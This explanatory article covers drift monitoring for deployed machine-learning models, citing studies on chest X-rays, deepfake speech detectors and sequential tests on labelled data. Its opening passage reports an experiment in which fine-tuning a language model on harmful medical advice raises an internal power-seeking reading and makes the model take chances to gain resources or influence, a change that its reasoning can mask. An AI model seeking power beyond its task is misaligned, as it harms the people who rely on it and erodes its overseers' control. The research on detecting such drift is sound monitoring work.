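Trait readings can reveal changes that ordinary behavioural tests miss. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice with different shares of harmful answers. Kaplan then measured each copy's power-seeking direction and tested how often it declined chances to gain more resources or influence than its task required. The table compares each copy with one fine-tuned only on correct advice.

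| Harmful share of training answers | Power-seeking reading (share of its full shift) | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning off | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 4.7 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 49% | 15.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 75% | 71% | 30.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 90% | 94% | 36.1 points | 8.7 points |
| 100% | 100% | 42.9 points | 12.1 points |

When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour hardly changed until 90% of the training answers were harmful. The internal reading rose much earlier, in step with the change in the answers the model gave without reasoning. But Kaplan took the readings with reasoning switched off, so they don't show what the activations looked like after the model had reasoned.

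The power-seeking reading was also less specific than its name suggests. Fine-tuning on correct advice shifted the reading without making the model less aligned, and this shift was about twice as large as the further shift caused by harmful content. On some traits, two fine-tuning runs on the same data with different random seeds could differ by about 20% of the full shift. To attribute a shift to harmful content, an operator therefore needs to compare the model with one fine-tuned on matched harmless data and repeat the training with several seeds.

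## Does a drift alarm mean that the model is failing?

A drift alarm shows that a monitored distribution has changed, but a model can stay accurate after such a change and can fail without one. Suppose an encoder outputs two features, the shape of an object and the brightness of the image, and the head uses only the shape. A new camera raises the brightness by one standard deviation. The best possible domain classifier can then distinguish new features from old ones with 69% accuracy. Most tests on the features will raise an alarm with only a hundred images in each window, even though every prediction is the same as it would have been with the old camera.

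The day-and-night example shows the opposite error. The encoder keeps only one bit, $x_1$, which is equally likely to take either value at every night share. The distribution of the features therefore stays the same even as the stored head's accuracy falls to 50%.

### Why features can hide a shift

Processing data can only shrink the divergence between two distributions. Let $P$ be the reference distribution and $Q$ the live one. The features $z = f(x)$ are a function of the input, so the pair $(x, z)$ has the same divergence as $x$ alone, which splits into two parts:

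$$D(P_x\,\|\,Q_x) = D(P_z\,\|\,Q_z) + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,D(P_{x|z}\,\|\,Q_{x|z})$$

Neither term can be negative, so the divergence between the features is at most the divergence between the inputs. The last term is the hidden shift, the change among inputs that the encoder maps to the same features. In the day-and-night example, when half the inputs come from the night, the divergence between the inputs is 1 bit, and all of it is hidden.

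Nothing computed from $z$ can reveal a hidden shift, so adding a monitor on the head's outputs doesn't help. A monitor on the raw inputs could raise an alarm at the first night recording, because $x_3$ was never 1 by day.

The inequality holds for Kullback–Leibler divergence and for total variation, but not for every distance. Multiplying all features by 10, for instance, multiplies the squared Fréchet distance by 100. The inequality also assumes unlimited data. With the finite windows used in practice, drift is often easier to detect in reduced features than in raw pixels, as Rabanser and colleagues' detection rates show.

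Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to construct an input shift that leaves the reduced features unchanged, but they speculate that such shifts are very unlikely unless someone designs them. They may be right about shifts that don't move the features at all, but a monitor also misses shifts that move the features too little to stand out from ordinary variation, which is a much easier condition to meet.

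### Alarms without harm

*Failing Loudly* contained two clear cases of harmless drift. In one, Rabanser and colleagues used photographs of 100 objects, with reference images taken at angles from 0 to 175 degrees and live images from 180 to 355 degrees. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The other case was MNIST's official split into training and test images, which people usually treat as random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. A test on the pixels gave a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$, but the difference didn't affect accuracy.

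One proposed way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones is to label the live examples that a domain classifier most confidently identifies as live, then check the model's accuracy on them. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the examples. But because these examples are chosen for being unusual, accuracy on them can be much lower than overall accuracy. If a fault ruins 1% of the images and the model fails on all of them, its accuracy on the chosen examples may be close to zero even though its overall accuracy has fallen by only about one percentage point.

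Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a natural shift, the arrival of COVID-19. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario, and a classifier for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. Their most sensitive monitor combined an autoencoder's features with the classifier's outputs and used maximum mean discrepancy to compare windows of these combined vectors. It detected the start and end of the first wave, with some delay, but the classifier's average ROC-AUC barely changed.

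A stable average is weak evidence that the classifier remained safe to use. COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings, so failing to recognise it could not lower the average. The answers counted as correct came from software that extracts findings from radiologists' reports, and a new disease may change how radiologists write those reports. When Kore and colleagues artificially increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the average scores changed by less than 3%, but the scores for some individual findings changed more.

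The alarms depended heavily on which patients became more common. With 4,000 images in each window, the monitor detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but patients over 65 had to increase by 30% to trigger an alarm. The ROC-AUC was fairly stable under most of these changes, so the difference in sensitivity did not reflect a difference in how much they harmed the model's performance. With windows of the same size, the monitor also detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 images per window it detected none of the increases, which went up to 50%.

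### Moving features without moving outputs

These studies compare alarms with measured accuracy, which is itself uncertain. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, removed that uncertainty by constructing a shift that provably cannot affect the predictions. A linear head computes its raw scores, or logits, as $Wz + b$. If a movement $\delta$ satisfies $W\delta = 0$, then

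$$W(z + \delta) + b = Wz + b$$

and every output stays the same. Their chest X-ray classifiers have 1,024 features but only 18 outputs, which leaves 1,013 independent directions of this kind. The researchers took the direction in which the features normally vary most, removed the part that affects the outputs, and moved all the features along the rest.

They did this at three strengths in two models. A monitor on the features raised an alarm in all six cases, and a monitor on five of the logits raised none. No output changed by more than about $4 \times 10^{-14}$, which is rounding error. The features moved no further than ordinary changes to the images can move them.

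Badea and colleagues then altered the images in ten ways, including brightness, blur and rotation, at three strengths each. Across both models, the feature monitor raised an alarm for 97% of the conditions and the logit monitor for 52%. Typically, about 87% of the features' squared movement was in directions that could not affect the five logits.

The feature monitor's distances were also poor predictors of harm as measured by the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. The researchers tested whether each monitor's readings could predict the increase in this score under new kinds of image change. Always guessing the average increase gave an average error of 0.0148. Predictions based on the features did no better, with average errors of 0.0153 and 0.0164, but those based on the average movement of the predicted probabilities had an average error of only 0.0068.

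The order was reversed for a loss of ROC-AUC. Maximum mean discrepancy on the features predicted the loss with 43% less error than guessing the average, whereas the movement of the probabilities had 63% more error than that guess. Adding the same amount to every probability worsens the Brier score but doesn't change the ranking of patients, so a monitor that tracks one kind of harm well can track another badly. These comparisons of monitors may not hold in clinical use, because the image changes were artificial and the two models had a ROC-AUC of only 0.73 and 0.71 on this dataset.

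### Harm without alarms

In the same study, the feature monitor also failed to detect shifts that made predictions worse. In two newer image encoders, Badea and colleagues shifted the features as little as possible to raise all five logits by a fixed amount, and they tested three amounts. At the two larger amounts, the Brier score got worse and the logit monitor raised an alarm every time. The feature monitor raised no alarm at any of the three amounts, because a small shift in a direction that the head weights heavily can change the predictions a lot.

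Monitors can miss harm on real recordings too. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for classifiers that distinguish genuine from synthetic speech. It measures how far each recording's features lie from those of the genuine and the fake training recordings, scaled by how much the features normally vary. The monitor sends a recording to a human reviewer if it is far from both groups or close to both, where "far" from a group means further than 95% of that group's own training recordings.

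They tested two detector designs, AASIST and MHFA, each trained on one of two benchmarks, ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5. In-the-Wild is a third, more realistic collection. The error below is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector is as likely to accept a fake as to reject a genuine recording.

| Detector | Training set | ASVspoof 2019: error, alerts | ASVspoof 5: error, alerts | In-the-Wild: error, alerts |
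|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | ASVspoof 2019 | 0.1%, 17.9% | 10.9%, 23.2% | 7.0%, 75.5% |
| MHFA | ASVspoof 2019 | 1.4%, 21.0% | 17.5%, 20.3% | 7.3%, 58.3% |
| AASIST | ASVspoof 5 | 7.8%, 99.7% | 3.6%, 78.0% | 8.6%, 90.7% |
| MHFA | ASVspoof 5 | 18.2%, 95.1% | 4.4%, 81.1% | 18.2%, 79.5% |

The monitor's alert rate is a poor guide to a detector's error rate. Prokeš and colleagues conclude that the monitor correctly alerts operators to a mismatch between datasets, and the alert rates are high for In-the-Wild. But when the MHFA detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 was tested on ASVspoof 5 instead of its own benchmark, its error rate rose from 1.4% to 17.5%, while the alert rate fell slightly. The detectors trained on ASVspoof 5 had alert rates of about 80% even on their own benchmark, where they made few errors, partly because the test recordings come from speakers and speech generators absent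 from the training set.

With the monitor, the system accepted far fewer fakes as genuine without review. For the AASIST detector trained on ASVspoof 5 and tested on ASVspoof 2019, the share of fakes accepted this way fell from 59.4% to 0.15%. But the monitor sent 99.7% of the recordings to review, and sending all of them would have reduced the share to zero. The detector misclassified roughly four in ten of the recordings that were not sent to review.

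### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Neither a better distance nor a better choice of layer can make a monitor without labels detect every failure. The proof takes two steps:

1. If $P(x)$ stays the same, anything computed from unlabelled inputs and a fixed model, including every distance and confidence score, has the same distribution before and after the change.
2. If the correct answer to every yes/no question reverses, a model that was right 95% of the time is now right 5% of the time.

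A monitor that raises false alarms 5% of the time will therefore detect this change 5% of the time, however much data it receives. Every method that estimates accuracy without labels must make an assumption that rules out such changes.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) made this requirement exact in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Someone who knows the full reference distribution and the live distribution of inputs can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on live data only if this knowledge, together with their assumptions about the shift, uniquely determines the live $P(y \mid x)$. Anyone who knew $P(y \mid x)$ could also construct the best possible classifier, so in general estimating accuracy is as hard as finding that classifier.

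For example, suppose a shadow appears on the scans of 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and a model diagnoses everyone with a shadow as sick. In the reference data, 10% of patients are sick, 18% have a shadow, and the model is right 90% of the time. Later, 50% of patients have a shadow, which could happen in two ways that look the same in unlabelled scans. If half of the patients are now sick (label shift), the model is still right 90% of the time. If shadows have become more common but still indicate disease as often as before (covariate shift), only half of the patients with a shadow are sick, and the model is right 74% of the time.

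### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg and colleagues propose a simple method called average thresholded confidence. It picks a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled reference examples below it equals the model's error rate on those examples. It then estimates the live error rate as the share of live examples below the same threshold. For example, if a model makes 80 errors on 1,000 reference examples, the threshold is placed so that 80 of the 1,000 fall below it. If 150 of 1,000 live examples fall below that threshold, the estimated error rate is 15%. Across several image and text benchmarks, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

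The method assumes that a threshold chosen to match the error rate on reference data will also match it on live data. This assumption fails if the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same, because the confidence scores don't change. It also fails under a hidden covariate shift. In the day-and-night example, the estimated accuracy would stay at its daytime value while the true accuracy fell to 50%.

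Another approach, importance weighting, estimates the model's live accuracy from labelled reference examples. It weights each example by $P_{\text{live}}(x)/P_{\text{ref}}(x)$, so that inputs that have become more common count for more. This is valid if $P(y \mid x)$ hasn't changed and the live inputs all resemble some reference inputs. Computing the weights from features $z$ requires the stronger assumption that $P(y \mid z)$ hasn't changed, which can fail even under pure covariate shift if the encoder maps different inputs to the same features.

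*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* measures the error when the assumption is wrong. A decision-tree model predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. The data shift either because customers became less active or because a database fault recorded zero activity for a random half of them. Importance weighting treats both as changes in customers' behaviour. Optimal transport, another estimator, matches each live record to a reference record and reuses the reference record's label. This is correct only if the recorded values changed and the customers did not. The table gives the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1.

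| What changed | Assume the score is unchanged | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The database recorded false zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well for the change it assumes. When both changes occur, each does worse than assuming no change. The database fault is concept shift in the recorded data, because a zero no longer means what it used to.

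Another approach is to train a second model to predict where the deployed model will be wrong. Amoukou and colleagues developed a version that monitors the share of inputs with a high predicted error. It relies on inputs and errors being related as they were in the labelled data, so it too misses drift in which only the correct answers change. Badea and colleagues tried a simplified version on their X-rays, but their error predictors explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in error between images. They caution that this is not a fair test of the original method.

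### A test that tolerates harmless shifts

A monitor can also learn which changes to ignore. *Learning to Test* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to physical systems such as power grids, testing whether more than a permitted share $\alpha$ of operating conditions now lead to instability. The same reasoning would apply to a deployed model if we replaced "the system becomes unstable" with "the model is wrong".

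They train an encoder on conditions whose outcomes are known. Let $R_0$ be the distribution of its features for stable cases and $R_1$ the distribution for unstable ones. The method assumes that both distributions stay the same after deployment and that only the share $p$ of unstable cases changes. The live features then follow the mixture $(1-p)R_0 + pR_1$. The test compares this with the mixture for $p = \alpha/2$, and for suitable distances $d$, such as total variation, the result is

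$$d = \left|p - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\right| \cdot d(R_0, R_1)$$

If $p$ is between 0 and $\alpha$, the distance is at most $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,d(R_0,R_1)$, so the test can use this value as its threshold, with an allowance for chance. Changes to an input that don't alter the encoder's output don't affect the result.

The table compares the method with an ordinary test on the inputs. Both were set to raise false alarms 10% of the time.

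| System | Input test: false alarms, misses | *Learning to Test*: false alarms, misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 100%, 47% | 14%, 0% |
| Pendulum | 100%, 0% | 13%, 2% |
| Power grid | 1%, 18% | 10%, 1% |

The input test raised an alarm at every harmless shift for the spring and the pendulum. The power-grid experiment was less demanding because the researchers changed only the proportion of unstable cases, which guaranteed that their assumption held.

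The method fails under concept shift. If the spring weakens, the same starting conditions lead to instability more often, but the encoder's features for those conditions don't change, so the test doesn't raise an alarm. Zheng and colleagues prove that small violations of the assumption are tolerable, but training doesn't ensure that violations will be small.

### Sequential tests on labelled data

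With some labels, an operator can test for harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, compare the model's average loss on labelled live examples with its loss on reference data. Let $U_{\text{ref}}$ be an upper confidence limit for the reference loss, $L_t$ a lower confidence limit for the live loss after $t$ labels, and $\varepsilon$ the increase that the operator is willing to accept. The test raises an alarm when

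$$L_t > U_{\text{ref}} + \varepsilon$$

An ordinary confidence limit is valid for one planned check, so checking it after every label would eventually produce a false alarm. The limits used here hold at all times simultaneously. If the true increase never exceeds $\varepsilon$, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most a chosen $\delta$. The guarantee requires a loss with a known maximum and independent examples, but it allows the distribution to keep drifting.

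Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a digit classifier on MNIST images with three distortions (blur, a zigzag line and a sideways shift of the digit) and accepted an increase in error of up to 10 percentage points. Only the sideways shift was consistently harmful, although it looks the least serious to a person. When they added three levels of fog to CIFAR-10 images, only the thickest consistently did unacceptable harm.

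This test requires no assumption about concept shift, because the labels reveal it, but the labels must be correct and come from a representative sample of live inputs. If a bank investigates only the transactions its model flags, for example, the labelled data will contain none of the fraud the model misses.

Larger increases in error take fewer labels to detect. Suppose $U_{\text{ref}}$ is 7% and $\varepsilon$ is 5 points, so $L_t$ must exceed 12%. For a single planned check, it takes roughly 540 labels to detect a true error of 15%, but about 25 to detect one of 30%. Limits that hold at all times require more labels.

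When the data drift, the test averages over the whole deployment, so it can react slowly to late failures. If a model has an error of 5% over its first 9,000 labelled examples and 25% after that, the average takes another 3,000 examples to reach 10%. One remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. The average time to a false alarm is then at least $1/\delta$ examples, so guaranteeing an average of at least 10,000 requires a $\delta$ of 0.0001. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another method, whose expected delay is shorter when the loss increases more.

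### Getting more from a few labels

Prediction-powered methods combine a small labelled sample with plentiful unlabelled data. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this idea to monitoring. In its basic form, a second model predicts the loss $\hat\ell$ on all $N$ live inputs, and $n$ labelled ones correct the result:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat\ell_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\ell_j - \hat\ell_j\right)$$

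If the predicted error averages 8%, and the true error on a random labelled sample is 5 points higher than the prediction for that sample, adding those 5 points as a correction gives an estimate of 13%. Poor predictions don't bias the estimate, but they make the correction more variable, so more labels are needed for the same precision. If only the correct answers change, and not the inputs, the average predicted error stays the same and the correction accounts for the entire increase.

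Podkopaev and Ramdas's test raises an alarm when a lower limit on the error shows that the model has become worse. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* instead requires evidence that the error is low enough for the model to keep operating normally. The controller computes an upper limit on the current error from labels sampled uniformly at random within a recent window, and this limit must be below a target. Otherwise, the system abstains or hands cases to a person while the operator considers retraining.

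The two rules differ most when labels are scarce. With 5 errors in 50 labels, a standard 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 3% to 22%. If the highest acceptable error rate is 15%, the lower limit of 3% doesn't justify an alarm, but with an upper limit of 22%, the operator can't assume the model is safe. Operators should choose between the rules based on how much harm a missed failure would do.

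### What to combine

Badea and colleagues recommend at least three layers of monitoring: one on the images or features, one on the outputs or predicted errors, and one on labels that arrive later. An encoder can hide shifts in its inputs, so monitoring the inputs and the features separately is safer. A labelled sample can also be used to fit a new head.

| What to monitor | What it detects | What it can miss |
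|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs, or features from a different encoder | New equipment, broken preprocessing, and shifts that the model's own encoder discards | Changes in the correct answers |
| Features that enter the head | Shifts in whatever the encoder keeps | Shifts among inputs that the encoder merges |
| Predictions and confidence | Shifts that change the model's answers | New errors that leave the mix of answers unchanged |
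| Accuracy on a random labelled sample | Any sufficiently large fall in accuracy, including one from concept shift | Small falls, and failures in rare groups |
| Accuracy of a new head fitted to labelled live data | Whether the features still contain usable information | Information that this kind of head cannot read |

An alarm based only on the features is a reason to check the equipment and preprocessing and to collect more labels, but it is not enough reason to withdraw the model. Kore and colleagues point out that drift monitoring can also show that the labelled sample is out of date. Suppose a model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital labels 90 men and 10 women each month to match its patients. The measured error is 9.2%. If the patients become 90% women, the true error rises to 18.8%, but the hospital will still measure 9.2% until it changes the mix of men and women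 in the sample.

Rare groups need to be sampled separately, because a group that makes up 1% of inputs contributes about three of every 300 random labels, too few to reveal even a serious failure. Some random labelling also has to continue when there are no drift alarms, because if the correct answers change but the inputs don't, drift monitors raise no more alarms than they would by chance.
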